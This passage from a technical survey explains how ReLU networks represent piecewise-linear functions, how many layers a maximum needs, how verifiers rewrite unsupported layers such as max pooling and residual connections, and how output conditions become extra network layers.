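The proof first cuts the domain along every set where two of the affine functions $g_1,\dots,g_k$ are equal. Inside each resulting cell, no two of them are equal, so their order from smallest to largest never changes and $f$ cannot switch from one to another without a jump. Therefore $f$ equals a single $g_i$ throughout the cell.

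For each cell $Q$, let $S_Q$ contain every $i$ for which $g_i\ge f$ on $Q$, and let $F_Q$ be the minimum of those $g_i$. Then $F_Q=f$ on $Q$, because $f$ equals one of these $g_i$ there and the others are at least as large. If each $F_Q$ is also at most $f$ outside $Q$, the maximum of all the $F_Q$ is $f$.

To show this, take a point $a$ inside $Q$ and any other point $b$. It suffices to find a piece $g_i$ with

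$$g_i(a)\ge f(a)\qquad\text{and}\qquad g_i(b)\le f(b).$$

Because the order inside $Q$ is fixed, $g_i(a)\ge f(a)$ puts $i$ in $S_Q$, and then $F_Q(b)\le g_i(b)\le f(b)$.

Such a piece always exists. We can find it by comparing $f$ with the straight line from $(a, f(a))$ to $(b, f(b))$. If $f$ starts out along or below this line, its first piece starts at $f(a)$ and, extended to $b$, ends at or below $f(b)$. If $f$ starts out above the line, it must return to it at $b$ or earlier. The piece on which it first returns has a smaller slope than the line, so its extension lies above the line at $a$ and on or below it at $b$.

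Clipping to $[0,1]$ shows the construction at work. The pieces are $0$, $x$ and $1$, and they tie at $x=0$ and $x=1$, which gives three cells:

| Cell | Value of $f$ | Pieces at least as large as $f$ | Their minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x<0$ | $0$ | $0,\;1$ | $0$ |
| $0<x<1$ | $x$ | $x,\;1$ | $\min(x,1)$ |
| $x>1$ | $1$ | $x,\;1$ | $\min(x,1)$ |

The maximum of the last column is $\max(0,\min(x,1))$, which is the usual way to write clipping.

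Turning the theorem into a network is now routine. One affine map computes all the $g_i$. The minimum of $s$ numbers takes $s-1$ uses of the identity for two numbers, and the maximum of $m$ numbers takes $m-1$. The total is at most

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(|S_j|-1\bigr)+(m-1)$$

A continuous piecewise-linear function $f$ with one output and finitely many pieces can be written as a maximum of minima of affine functions. Maxima and minima can be built from additions and ReLUs, so a finite ReLU network computes $f$ exactly. A function with several outputs can be computed with one such network per output. The networks in TLLVerifyBench, the benchmark with parallel paths, have this max-min form, and TLL stands for "two-level lattice".

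### The converse

Conversely, affine maps and ReLU produce only continuous piecewise-linear functions. These functions are continuous because affine maps and ReLU are continuous, and so is any composition of them.

In a network with $N$ ReLUs, call a ReLU "on" if its input is at least zero and "off" if its input is at most zero, and suppose we fix one of these choices for every ReLU. The inputs to the first layer's ReLUs are affine functions of $x$, so the choices for that layer are linear inequalities on $x$. Where they hold, each ReLU either copies its input or returns zero, so the layer's output is also an affine function of $x$. The same reasoning applies to each later layer in turn. Each pattern of choices therefore gives a polyhedron on which the whole network is affine. There are at most $2^N$ patterns, and together their polyhedra cover every input.

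Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, proves the statement this way and gives a formula for each affine piece. A pattern replaces the ReLUs of a layer by a diagonal matrix $D$ with 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", so the layer becomes $D(Wx+b)$. In the two-neuron example with $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, the pattern "on, off" gives

$$y=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_1\\x_2\end{pmatrix}=x_1+x_2,$$

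which matches the table of pieces for that network.

*A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) relies on the more general fact that any composition of piecewise-linear layers, including max pooling, is itself piecewise linear. If the layers are also continuous, the max-min theorem applies to the whole network, so an affine-and-ReLU network can reproduce it exactly. Conversely, every finite ReLU network computes a continuous piecewise-linear function, so none can exactly reproduce the floor function or sigmoid, because floor has jumps and sigmoid is curved.

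### The median of three numbers

The median of $a$, $b$ and $c$ is the middle one in size. It equals $c$ if $c$ lies between the other two, and otherwise it is whichever of $a$ and $b$ is nearer to $c$. As a maximum and minima of pairs,

$$\operatorname{med}(a,b,c)=\max\bigl(\min(a,b),\;\min(\max(a,b),\,c)\bigr).$$

The formula contains four comparisons, but $\min(a,b)$ and $\max(a,b)$ can share a ReLU. If later steps may use earlier values, three ReLUs are enough:

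$$\begin{aligned}
r_1&=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b), &\min(a,b)&=a-r_1,\quad \max(a,b)=b+r_1,\\
r_2&=\mathrm{ReLU}(b+r_1-c), &\min(\max(a,b),c)&=b+r_1-r_2,\\
r_3&=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-2r_1+r_2), &\operatorname{med}(a,b,c)&=b+r_1-r_2+r_3.
\end{aligned}$$

For $(3,8,5)$, the first difference is $3-8=-5$, so $r_1=0$, and the minimum and maximum of the first two entries are 3 and 8. Then $r_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(8-5)=3$, so the smaller of 8 and 5 is $8-3=5$. The last ReLU gives $r_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(3-8+3)=0$, and the result is $8+0-3+0=5$.

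This network is not a plain chain. The input $b$, for instance, goes into all three ReLUs and into the output. For verifiers that accept only chains, a value that a later layer needs has to pass through every ReLU layer on the way. Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, uses the standard device for this,

$$x=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),$$

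which costs two extra ReLUs per value and layer. A strictly layered median then looks like this:

| Layer | ReLUs | Values for $(3,8,5)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $p=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$, $q=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$, two to carry $b$, two to carry $c$ | $p=0$, $q=5$, $b=8-0$, $c=5-0$ |
| 2 | $r_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(b+p-c)$, $d=\mathrm{ReLU}(p+q)$, two to carry $h=b+p$ | $r_2=3$, $d=5$, $h=8-0$ |
| 3 | $r_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(r_2-d)$, two to carry $h-r_2$ | $r_3=0$, $h-r_2=5-0$ |

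The output is $(h-r_2)+r_3=5$. Here $h$ is the larger of $a$ and $b$, and $d$ is the distance between them. Since $d$ is never negative, a single ReLU passes it through unchanged. The count has risen from 3 to 13.

A different formula saves a layer. The median is $c$ clipped to the interval between $a$ and $b$, so with $\ell=\min(a,b)$ and $h=\max(a,b)$,

$$\operatorname{med}(a,b,c)=\ell+\mathrm{ReLU}(c-\ell)-\mathrm{ReLU}(c-h).$$

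With values passed forward, this again takes three ReLUs, but two of them can now be computed in parallel. The strictly layered version needs 10 ReLUs in two layers. The first layer has the same six, and the second has the two in the formula and two to carry $\ell$.

In a verification query, carrying a value through a layer can take one ReLU instead of two, because the box gives every input a lower limit. If $x\ge l$, then $x=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-l)+l$, and this ReLU is never unstable. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ all lie between 0 and 10, the two-layer median needs 7 ReLUs, three of which only carry values.

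### How many layers a maximum needs

The max-min construction gets deeper as the number of pieces grows. Another representation avoids this. Wang and Sun proved in 2005 that every continuous piecewise-linear function of $n$ variables is a finite sum of terms

$$\pm\max\bigl(A_1(x),\dots,A_{n+1}(x)\bigr),$$

where each $A_i$ is affine and differs from term to term. The median is an example, since it equals the sum of the three numbers minus their maximum and minus their minimum:

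$$\operatorname{med}(a,b,c)=a+b+c-\max(a,b,c)+\max(-a,-b,-c).$$

A network can compute all the terms in parallel, and its last affine map adds them up. It therefore has the same depth as a network that computes the maximum of $n+1$ numbers, however many pieces the function has.

*Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (Arora, Basu, Mianjy and Mukherjee, 2018) combines this theorem with a network that takes the maximum of each pair of numbers, then pairs up the results and repeats until one number is left. Each round uses one hidden layer and halves how many numbers remain, so the maximum of $n$ numbers needs $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ hidden layers, and every continuous piecewise-linear function of $n$ variables needs at most $\lceil\log_2(n+1)\rceil$.

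For several years, nobody knew whether this could be improved. Mukherjee and Basu showed in 2017 that computing the maximum of three numbers needs two hidden layers. Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella then conjectured that the tournament is optimal for every $n$. Haase, Hertrich and Loho proved the conjecture in 2023 for networks with integer weights. In 2025 Averkov, Hojny and Merkert proved a weaker bound of at least $\lceil\log_3 n\rceil$ hidden layers for the maximum of $n$ numbers when the weights are decimal fractions.

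For general weights the conjecture was false. Bakaev, Brunck and co-authors, in a preprint of 2025, computed the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers, where a tournament needs three. Rueß, Averkov and colleagues (2026), in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*, reached twelve numbers by computer search. They combined terms of the form

$$\max\Bigl\{\sum_{i}\max(x_{a_i},x_{b_i}),\;\sum_{i}\max(x_{c_i},x_{d_i})\Bigr\},$$

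whose inner maxima fit in the first layer and whose outer maximum fits in the second. A maximum does not depend on the order of its inputs, so they averaged each term over all orderings and then had to check only inputs that are already sorted. On sorted inputs every inner maximum is simply one of the inputs. What remains is a finite system of linear equations for the coefficients: all the bends must cancel, and the linear part must equal the largest input.

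Wang and Basu independently found such formulas for five to eight numbers in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks* (2026). For eight numbers, they solved a system of 21,953 equations in 193,623 unknowns. The systems for nine and ten numbers were too large for them to solve exactly.

Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026), in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need*, then settled the problem: two hidden layers suffice for every continuous piecewise-linear function, in any number of variables. One of their two proofs uses terms of the form

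$$\max\Bigl(\gamma\cdot x,\;\sum_i\max(a_i\cdot x,\;b_i\cdot x)\Bigr).$$

A signed sum of these terms equals the maximum of $n$ numbers plus a remainder. The remainder is a combination of maxima of fewer than $n$ linear functions, so we can handle it by induction on $n$.

| Work | Hidden layers sufficient for a maximum of $n$ numbers | Largest $n$ with two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and co-authors, 2018 | $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ | 4 |
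| Bakaev and co-authors, 2025 | $\lceil\log_3(n-2)\rceil+1$ | 5 |
| Rueß and colleagues, 2026 | $\lceil\log_6(n/2)\rceil+1$ | 12 |
| Brunck and colleagues, 2026 | 2 | Every $n$ |

The final result appears in a preprint from October 2026, but there is good reason to trust it. The AI tool Claude Code translated the proof for maxima into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the mathematicians confirmed that the formal statement matched theirs. Brunck and colleagues also cite two concurrent proofs. One is in Zimmermann (2026), *Two Hidden Layers Suffice*, and also has a Lean version. It is not a fully independent confirmation, because Zimmermann describes his construction as inspired by theirs.

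The earlier lower bounds remain true, because the two-layer networks use weights that are neither integers nor decimal fractions. These bounds matter for real network files because floating-point weights are fractions whose denominators are powers of two, and the method of Averkov and co-authors gives the same $\lceil\log_3 n\rceil$ bound for those. So a network with floating-point weights and two hidden layers cannot compute the maximum of ten numbers exactly. Scaling the inequality often avoids this problem. For example, Myrisiotis gives a formula for 12 times the maximum of six numbers that contains only integers, and $12\max(x)\le 12t$ is equivalent to $\max(x)\le t$.

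### How many ReLUs it needs

Reducing the depth makes the network much wider. For the maximum of six numbers, the known constructions compare as follows:

| Construction | Hidden layers | ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, values passed forward | 3 | 5 |
| Tournament, strictly layered | 3 | 17 |
| Myrisiotis | 2 | 58 |
| Zimmermann's general formula | 2 | 315,894 |

The strictly layered tournament uses three ReLUs for each pair, one to compare the two numbers and two to carry one of them. In the second round it uses two more to carry the winner that has no opponent. Myrisiotis's network has 17 ReLUs in the first layer and 41 in the second. He found it by computer search and then proved it correct by hand. He notes that nobody knows the smallest possible widths.

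Zimmermann's construction works for any $N$. Its first layer has $\binom N2+N+1$ ReLUs and its second has $2^{O(N\log N)}$, which improves on the $2^{\Theta(N^2)}$ he gives for the recursive construction of Brunck and colleagues. For ten numbers, his formula still gives about 1.25 trillion ReLUs, while a tournament with values passed forward needs nine ReLUs. Some of this growth may be unavoidable, because *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (Safran, 2026) proves lower bounds on the width of networks that compute a maximum exactly.

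In verification, the number of unstable ReLUs matters far more than the number of layers, so the tournament is the better choice. It needs only $n-1$ ReLUs for $n$ numbers, but the verifier may bound the rewritten maximum less tightly than a maximum operation it supports natively.

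## How can an unsupported layer be replaced by supported ones?

Exact rewriting is one of three ways to handle a layer that a verifier does not support. A developer can also add a bound rule to the verifier, which leaves the network unchanged. Or the user can swap the layer for a similar one and retrain, but a proof about the new network does not apply to the old one.

### Folding batch normalisation into the layer before it

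At prediction time, batch normalisation multiplies each channel by a fixed number $s$ and adds $\beta-s\mu$. If the affine map $Wx+b$ comes directly before it, the two together compute

$$s\,(Wx+b)+\beta-s\mu \;=\; (sW)\,x+s\,(b-\mu)+\beta .$$

An affine layer $Wx+b$ followed by batch normalisation $y\mapsto s(y-\mu)+\beta$ can be replaced by one affine layer with weights $sW$ and bias $s(b-\mu)+\beta$. For example, suppose a layer with one output has $W=(2,-1)$ and $b=1$, and the batch normalisation has $s=3$, $\mu=3$ and $\beta=1$. The merged layer has weights $(6,-3)$ and bias $3(1-3)+1=-5$. At $x=(2,1)$, the original affine layer outputs $4$, which batch normalisation maps to $3(4-3)+1=4$. The merged layer also outputs $12-3-5=4$.

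For a convolution, $s$ multiplies the filter of its channel, and the stride (the filter's step size) and padding stay the same. If the batch normalisation has no suitable layer before it, for example because it follows a ReLU, the DNNV translator turns it into a separate convolution that only rescales and shifts each channel.

DNNV can then merge this convolution into the next one, unless the next one pads its input with zeros. Suppose the batch normalisation adds 5 to every entry, and the next layer puts a zero in front and then adds neighbouring pairs. The first output is $0+(x_1+5)=x_1+5$. A merged layer would pad the unshifted $x$ and add 5 for each member of the pair, including the zero, which gives $x_1+10$.

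Shriver and colleagues list seven simplifications in DNNV:

| Simplification | What it removes |
|---|---|
| Fold batch normalisation | `BatchNormalization` nodes |
| Remove identities | `Identity` nodes, `Concat` nodes with a single input, `Flatten` nodes whose input is already flat |
| Combine `MatMul` and `Add` into `Gemm` | The separate addition |
| Merge consecutive `Gemm` nodes | One of the two |
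| Merge consecutive convolutions | The first one, if it only rescales and shifts channels and neither pads with zeros |
| Bundle padding | `Pad` nodes directly before a convolution or max pooling |
| Move activations backward | Nothing, but it places each activation before any reshaping, so that later steps have fewer patterns to recognise |

All seven leave the network's function unchanged, apart from rounding. But none of them removes a nonlinear operation or a parallel path, or turns a convolution into a plain matrix, so DNNV could not run convolutional networks on Reluplex, or residual networks on tools that accept only chains.

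### Convolution and transposed convolution as matrices

The convolution matrix shown earlier also works for images, once the user flattens each image into a vector.

Transposed convolution works in the other direction. Each input places a scaled copy of the filter in the output, and overlapping copies add up. With two inputs, a filter $(w_0,w_1,w_2)$ and a stride of 2, this is

$$\begin{pmatrix}y_0\\y_1\\y_2\\y_3\\y_4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}w_0&0\\w_1&0\\w_2&w_0\\0&w_1\\0&w_2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_0\\x_1\end{pmatrix}.$$

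The transpose of this matrix is the matrix of an ordinary convolution with the same filter and stride, which explains the name.

Transposed convolution can also be written exactly without the large matrix, as two affine steps. The first inserts a zero between neighbouring inputs, turning $(x_0,x_1)$ into $(x_0,0,x_1)$. The second is an ordinary convolution with stride 1, suitable padding and, in most libraries' convention, the filter reversed.

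### Max pooling as a tree of comparisons

Max pooling needs ReLUs, because it is not affine. For a window of four numbers, the tournament from the previous section gives

$$\begin{aligned}
m_1&=x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\\
m_2&=x_4+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_4),\\
\max(x_1,\dots,x_4)&=m_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(m_1-m_2).
\end{aligned}$$

Max pooling usually follows a ReLU, so its inputs are never negative and one ReLU can carry a value forward unchanged. That gives a plain chain for the window:

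$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&-1\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\;\to\;\mathrm{ReLU}\;\to\;\begin{pmatrix}1&1&-1&-1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}\;\to\;\mathrm{ReLU}\;\to\;\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

For $(3,8,5,6)$ the first ReLU layer outputs $(0,8,0,6)$, the second outputs $(2,6)$, and the sum is 8.

Every window uses the same three matrices, so the whole pooling layer becomes three convolutions with two ReLU layers between them. The first convolution has a stride of two and four filters per channel, and the other two have 1×1 kernels.

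The comparisons make the rewritten network harder to verify. VGGNet-16's first pooling layer has 802,816 windows, and each needs three ReLUs that may be unstable, about 2.4 million in total. So a tool like Bright could read the rewritten network but might well not reach an answer.

*Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (Zhong, Wang and Khoo, 2023) says DNNV can convert max pooling in this way, although the conversion isn't among DNNV's seven listed simplifications. Shriver and colleagues do describe a collision-detection benchmark in which fully connected layers and ReLUs had replaced max pooling so that Marabou and a generalised Reluplex could run it.

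### Turning residual connections into a chain

A residual block computes $y=x+W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x+b_1)+b_2$. In a chain, $x$ has to go through the ReLU layer too. If every entry of $x+B$ is at least zero on the input set, then

$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\begin{pmatrix}W_1\\I\end{pmatrix}x+\begin{pmatrix}b_1\\B\end{pmatrix}\right),\qquad y=\begin{pmatrix}W_2&I\end{pmatrix}h+b_2-B .$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The lower half of $h$ is $x+B$, and the last layer subtracts $B$. For example, if $y=x+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$ with $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, we can set $B=1$. At $x=0.8$ the hidden layer outputs $0.3$ and $1.8$, so $y=0.6+1.8-1=1.4$, which matches the original formula.

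REDNet, a program by Zhong and colleagues, automates this for whole networks. It first writes every addition, concatenation, reshaping and convolution as a sum of affine maps, each of which may take its input from a different earlier layer. For example, it concatenates two numbers by multiplying one by $(1,0)^\top$ and the other by $(0,1)^\top$, then adding the results.

REDNet then takes the sum closest to the output and merges any consecutive affine maps. If the sum still takes input from several layers, REDNet moves it to the other side of a ReLU layer, using a shift like $B$ for any value that has to pass through. Each move leaves fewer ReLU layers in front of the last remaining sum, so the procedure ends, and the result is a chain of affine maps and ReLUs. The procedure can't handle a layer that multiplies two computed values.

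### Removing stable neurons

The chain can be very wide, so REDNet also shrinks it. It uses CROWN to bound each ReLU's input over the input set to find stable neurons, then deletes those that are always off and merges those that are always on.

In the worked example that Zhong and colleagues give, a layer of five ReLUs feeds two outputs, and both inputs lie between $-1$ and $1$. One ReLU is always off, three are always on, and one, with output $r$, is unstable. The three that are always on contribute only affine terms, so the outputs are

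$$y_1=(x_1-x_2+1)-r,\qquad y_2=(3x_1+x_2+7)+r .$$

REDNet sends both brackets through the ReLU layer to keep the network a chain. The second bracket is never below 3, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged. The first can fall to $-1$, so REDNet adds 1 before the ReLU and subtracts it afterwards. Three ReLUs now replace five.

In general, if $k$ always-on neurons feed a layer of $n$ neurons, $n$ neurons can replace them. This reduces the number of neurons only if $k$ is larger than $n$, so REDNet starts at the last hidden layer, which usually feeds about ten outputs, and works backwards.

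Zhong and colleagues tested REDNet on twelve image classifiers, with about 30 robustness queries for each. They left out queries with known counterexamples, so the results concern proofs only. The reduced networks had on average 10.6 times fewer ReLUs. α,β-CROWN proved 11 more properties within its limit of 300 seconds and was on average 1.52 times as fast. These are four of the networks:

| Network | ReLUs before | ReLUs after | Mean α,β-CROWN time before | After |
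|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 1,536 | 992 | 100.5 s | 89.8 s |
| Convolutional, small colour images | 62,464 | 6,495 | 26.9 s | 20.0 s |
| Residual, handwritten digits | 71,650 | 7,019 | 38.7 s | 22.4 s |
| Residual, 100 image classes | 286,820 | 7,207 | 14.3 s | 5.7 s |

REDNet shrank the last network forty-fold, but this made it only 2.5 times as fast to verify. This is not surprising, because the neurons that REDNet removes never need a case split. The merged layers are also fully connected, and Zhong and colleagues note that convolutions can be faster to compute.

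REDNet exports its result as a fully connected network in ONNX, which more tools can read. PRIMA, an incomplete verifier, crashed on the residual digit network. It could analyse the reduced version, but proved only 1 of 31 properties. VeriNet did not support two of the convolutional networks and proved 18 of 60 properties on their reduced versions. Venus still rejected the residual digit network after reduction, because it does not accept a ReLU as the last layer. Adding a final layer that multiplies by the identity matrix would presumably have fixed that.

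The reduced network matches the original only on the input set of one query, so every query needs its own network. The match also depends on the bounds that identify the stable neurons. If a bug made one of these bounds too tight, REDNet would delete a neuron that matters, and the verifier could not detect the error from the exported file. Rounding is another source of error, because Zhong and colleagues prove equivalence only for exact real arithmetic.

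### A decoder for wireless images

Le and colleagues used several approaches on one problem. Their network is part of DeepJSCC (deep joint source-channel coding). An encoder turns an image into up to 256 complex numbers, called symbols. A radio link distorts the symbols, and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. Besides PReLU and transposed convolution, they had to deal with fading, which is one way the radio link distorts the symbols.

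For PReLU, they extended the verifier with the bounds given earlier for slopes of at most 1. Rewriting would have worked just as well, because substituting the ReLU triangle into $az+(1-a)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ gives the same lines. A tool that supports a parallel path for $az$ would compute them without a new rule. It would also handle trained slopes above 1, where $1-a$ is treated like any other negative weight.

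For transposed convolution, they changed the model. Their replacement enlarges the input by copying each entry, then applies a convolution. If each entry appears twice and the convolution has the filter $(p,q)$, this equals a transposed convolution with the filter $(p,\,p+q,\,q)$. The middle weight is always the sum of the outer two, so the replacement can't reproduce a filter like $(1,0,1)$. They therefore had to train new decoders.

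The retraining may have been avoidable. If the verifier multiplies the copied entries by a fixed pattern of ones and zeros, only one copy of each remains, with zeros in between. An ordinary convolution with the old filter then reproduces the original layer. Le and colleagues use this identity in a proof but don't try it as a replacement for the layer.

Fading stays outside the decoder. After the receiver's correction, an unknown rotation remains, and it turns all the symbols by the same angle, at most $\delta$. A box around each symbol loses this connection, so the verifier has to allow for a different rotation of every symbol. Le and colleagues instead make the rotation itself an input. It is a complex number $h$ of length 1, and for a given image the symbol $s_i$ is a constant, so

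$$\begin{pmatrix}\mathrm{Re}(hs_i)\\ \mathrm{Im}(hs_i)\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\mathrm{Re}(s_i)&-\mathrm{Im}(s_i)\\ \mathrm{Im}(s_i)&\mathrm{Re}(s_i)\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\mathrm{Re}(h)\\ \mathrm{Im}(h)\end{pmatrix}.$$

They place this affine layer before the decoder and add the radio noise through separate inputs. The layer is exact, but the box for $h$ also contains numbers whose length is not 1, which only loosens the bounds.

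Sharing the rotation gave much tighter bounds on the mean absolute error of the rebuilt image, with pixel values between 0 and 1. For the small model at one noise level, allowing rotations of up to 10 degrees raised the bound from 0.32 to 0.52 with separate boxes, but only to 0.33 with the shared rotation. For the large model, sharing the rotation lowered the median bound over all settings from 0.46 to 0.27.

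The final test had 350 instances, each a combination of image, noise level and error limit, with rotations of up to 10 degrees. On the large decoder with ordinary training, no instance could be verified with either encoding. Le and colleagues fine-tuned the decoder with a penalty on its Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. On the fine-tuned decoder, 19 instances were verified with separate boxes and 192 with the shared rotation.

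This changed the model a second time, and the large decoder lost 2.01 decibels, about as much as with the switch to ReLU that Le and colleagues had rejected. The error limits were also lenient, since even the strictest, 0.25, allowed an average error of a quarter of the full brightness range.

They also sent ten images over a real radio link, 30 times each. The worst error was 0.082, below the largest certified bound of 0.128. However, the noise box does not cover every transmission. At a width of three standard deviations, which Le and colleagues give as an example, each coordinate stays inside the box 99.7% of the time, but under their noise model all 512 coordinates of a large-model signal stay inside together only about a quarter of the time.

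### Native support for more piecewise-linear activations

*Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) extends a star-set verifier with rules for leaky ReLU, hard tanh, hard sigmoid and the unit step. Hard tanh clips its input to an interval. Hard sigmoid rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 between two chosen points and is constant elsewhere. The unit step jumps from one value to another at a threshold.

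Their exact method splits a star wherever the function changes its formula, then applies the right affine map to each part. For hard tanh, this produces up to three stars. Rewriting hard tanh with two ReLUs gives the same three cases, because one of the four sign combinations of the ReLU inputs is impossible. Their over-approximate method keeps a single star and adds one variable and up to four inequalities for each hard tanh. The two-ReLU version can need two variables and six inequalities.

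The disadvantage of native support is that each new rule can introduce a mistake. When the input range includes the lower bend of the hard sigmoid but not the upper one, Antal and colleagues give the upper bound $u(x-l)/(u-l)$, which is the line for ReLU. Suppose the function rises between $-3$ and $3$, and the input lies between $-4$ and $-1$. At $x=-1$ this bound is $-1$, but the hard sigmoid is $1/3$. At $x=u$, the line should equal the hard sigmoid's value rather than $u$. The mistake may be only in the paper, not in the code. A tool that received the hard sigmoid as two ReLUs would need no new rule.

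The unit step is a better argument for native support, since affine maps and ReLU can't reproduce a jump. A case-splitting tool can easily handle it as two constant pieces. Antal and colleagues test the unit step on a small thermostat controller, which should switch the heater off between 22 and 23 degrees. The exact method found that the controller sometimes leaves the heater on and returned the complete set of inputs for which this happens.

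They also test a network that distinguishes rocks from metal cylinders by sonar. It has one layer of 60 ReLUs, followed by a hard sigmoid and a unit step on its single output. For one input, the exact method proved in 34 seconds that changes of up to 0.01 do not alter the label. The over-approximate method took 0.4 seconds and was inconclusive.

Both networks end in a unit step, which a user can remove. The thermostat's step returns "on" exactly when its input $y$ reaches the threshold, so a verifier that supports only affine maps and ReLU can check a linear inequality on $y$ instead. This also works for the sonar network if the step's threshold lies between 0 and 1. Its hard sigmoid never decreases, so the label depends only on whether the hard sigmoid's input reaches a fixed value. A step in the middle of a network can't be removed this way, because later layers use its output.

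## How does a condition on the outputs become extra layers?

Removing the thermostat's unit step turned the end of a network into a linear inequality in the query. A user can also do the reverse and turn a condition in the query into layers at the end of the network. The verifier then only has to check the sign of one number, however complicated the condition is.

Turning a condition into extra layers helps most with tools that accept few kinds of condition. As Shriver and colleagues explain, MIPVerify, which uses mixed-integer programming, accepts only local robustness properties. Neurify's users have to recompile the program for each new kind of property. Current competition tools read conditions that use "and" and "or" from VNN-LIB files, so their users rarely need extra layers for a condition on a single run of the network.

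### One number for the whole condition

A satisfaction function takes the network's outputs and returns a number that is at least zero exactly when the outputs meet the condition. For a single inequality $c\cdot y\ge b$, the function is $c\cdot y-b$. Bunel and colleagues append it to the network as a fully connected layer with weights $c$ and bias $-b$. The property holds if the smallest value of this new output over the input box is positive, and if that value is negative, the input that produces it is a counterexample.

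In the two-neuron example, where $y$ is at most 2, the requirement $y\le 2.5$ becomes $2.5-y$, whose minimum is $0.5$. The requirement $y\le 1.5$ becomes $1.5-y$, which is $-0.5$ at the input $(1,0)$. A positive minimum is the margin by which the property holds. Bunel and colleagues found that properties that were true or false by a large margin were easy to settle, while those with a small margin were much harder.

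"And" becomes a minimum, because the smaller of two numbers is at least zero only if both are. "Or" becomes a maximum, because the larger is at least zero if either is:

| Condition | Satisfaction function |
|---|---|
| $c\cdot y\ge b$ | $c\cdot y-b$ |
| $P$ and $Q$ | $\min(f_P,f_Q)$ |
| $P$ or $Q$ | $\max(f_P,f_Q)$ |

To remove a "not", the user moves it inwards until it applies to single inequalities, then reverses those inequalities. Moving it inwards uses the rule that "not ($P$ and $Q$)" means "(not $P$) or (not $Q$)". "If $P$ then $Q$" is the same as "(not $P$) or $Q$".

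DroNet, a network that steers a small drone, is a good example. From a camera image, it predicts a probability of collision $p$ and a steering angle $\theta$ in degrees. Shriver and colleagues want to check that if $p$ is at most $0.1$, then $\theta$ lies between $-5$ and $5$. Apart from a question about equality that comes up below, the satisfaction function is

$$f=\max\bigl(p-0.1,\;\min(\theta+5,\;5-\theta)\bigr).$$

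With $p=0.05$ and $\theta=8$, $f$ is $\max(-0.05,-3)=-0.05$, so the outputs break the requirement. With $p=0.3$ and the same angle, $f$ is $0.2$, so the outputs meet the requirement, which does not restrict the angle when a collision is likely. The identities for minimum and maximum turn $f$ into a network with two ReLUs.

The idea appeared early in this research, in Ehlers's *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017). Ehlers defines the verification problem only for conditions joined by "and", but notes that the network's structure can encode any other combination by adding an output neuron that is at least zero exactly when the combination is true. He does not give the layers for this, but Bunel and colleagues do, using a max-pooling unit for "or" and the identity $\min_i f_i=-\max_i(-f_i)$ for "and". Ehlers's verifier, Planet, supports max pooling natively,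 so it can analyse these layers without further rewriting.

The two papers use opposite signs. Users of Ehlers's solver encode a violation of the property, as in a VNN-LIB file, whereas Bunel and colleagues encode the property itself and look for a negative value.

Boetius and Leue first put the condition into disjunctive normal form, an "or" of "and"s. The "or" becomes a maximum and each "and" becomes a minimum, which gives a maximum of minima, a form that can represent any continuous piecewise-linear function. Converting to disjunctive normal form is optional, because minima and maxima can be nested in the same order as the "and"s and "or"s in the original condition.

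### Why margins cannot simply be added

Adding numbers looks like a cheaper way to combine conditions, and it works for truth values. The appendix of *Reluplex* (2017), the paper on the verifier of that name, translates logical formulas into networks whose inputs stand for "false" (0) and "true" (1). For an "or" of three terms it uses

$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(1-(q_1+q_2+q_3)\bigr)=\min(1,\;q_1+q_2+q_3),$$

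which is 1 if at least one term is 1. Łukasiewicz logic, in which truth values range from 0 to 1, has both kinds of "or". *A polynomial-size logical twin for neural networks* (2026) lists the maximum beside a sum capped at 1. The two agree when every value is 0 or 1.

Margins can be positive or negative, so a positive sum doesn't guarantee that every condition holds. For example, margins of $3$ and $-1$ add up to $2$, although the second condition fails. Addition works if a ReLU first sets all margins of one sign to zero, and DNNV's property reduction uses this.

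### DNNV's property reduction

DNNV turns a property into one or more queries, each with its own extra layers. It assumes that the condition on the outputs is a combination of linear inequalities, and it proceeds in four steps:

1. Negate the property and write the result in disjunctive normal form. Each part of the "or" is one alternative, meaning one way to violate the property.
2. Rewrite the inequalities of each alternative with the variables on the left, a constant on the right and $\le$ between them. Together they form a system $Ay\le b$, which describes a polyhedron of forbidden outputs.
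3. Append the layers $h=\mathrm{ReLU}(Ay-b)$ and $s=h_1+\dots+h_k$, where $k$ is the number of inequalities.
4. Ask the verifier to prove that $s>0$ for every allowed input.

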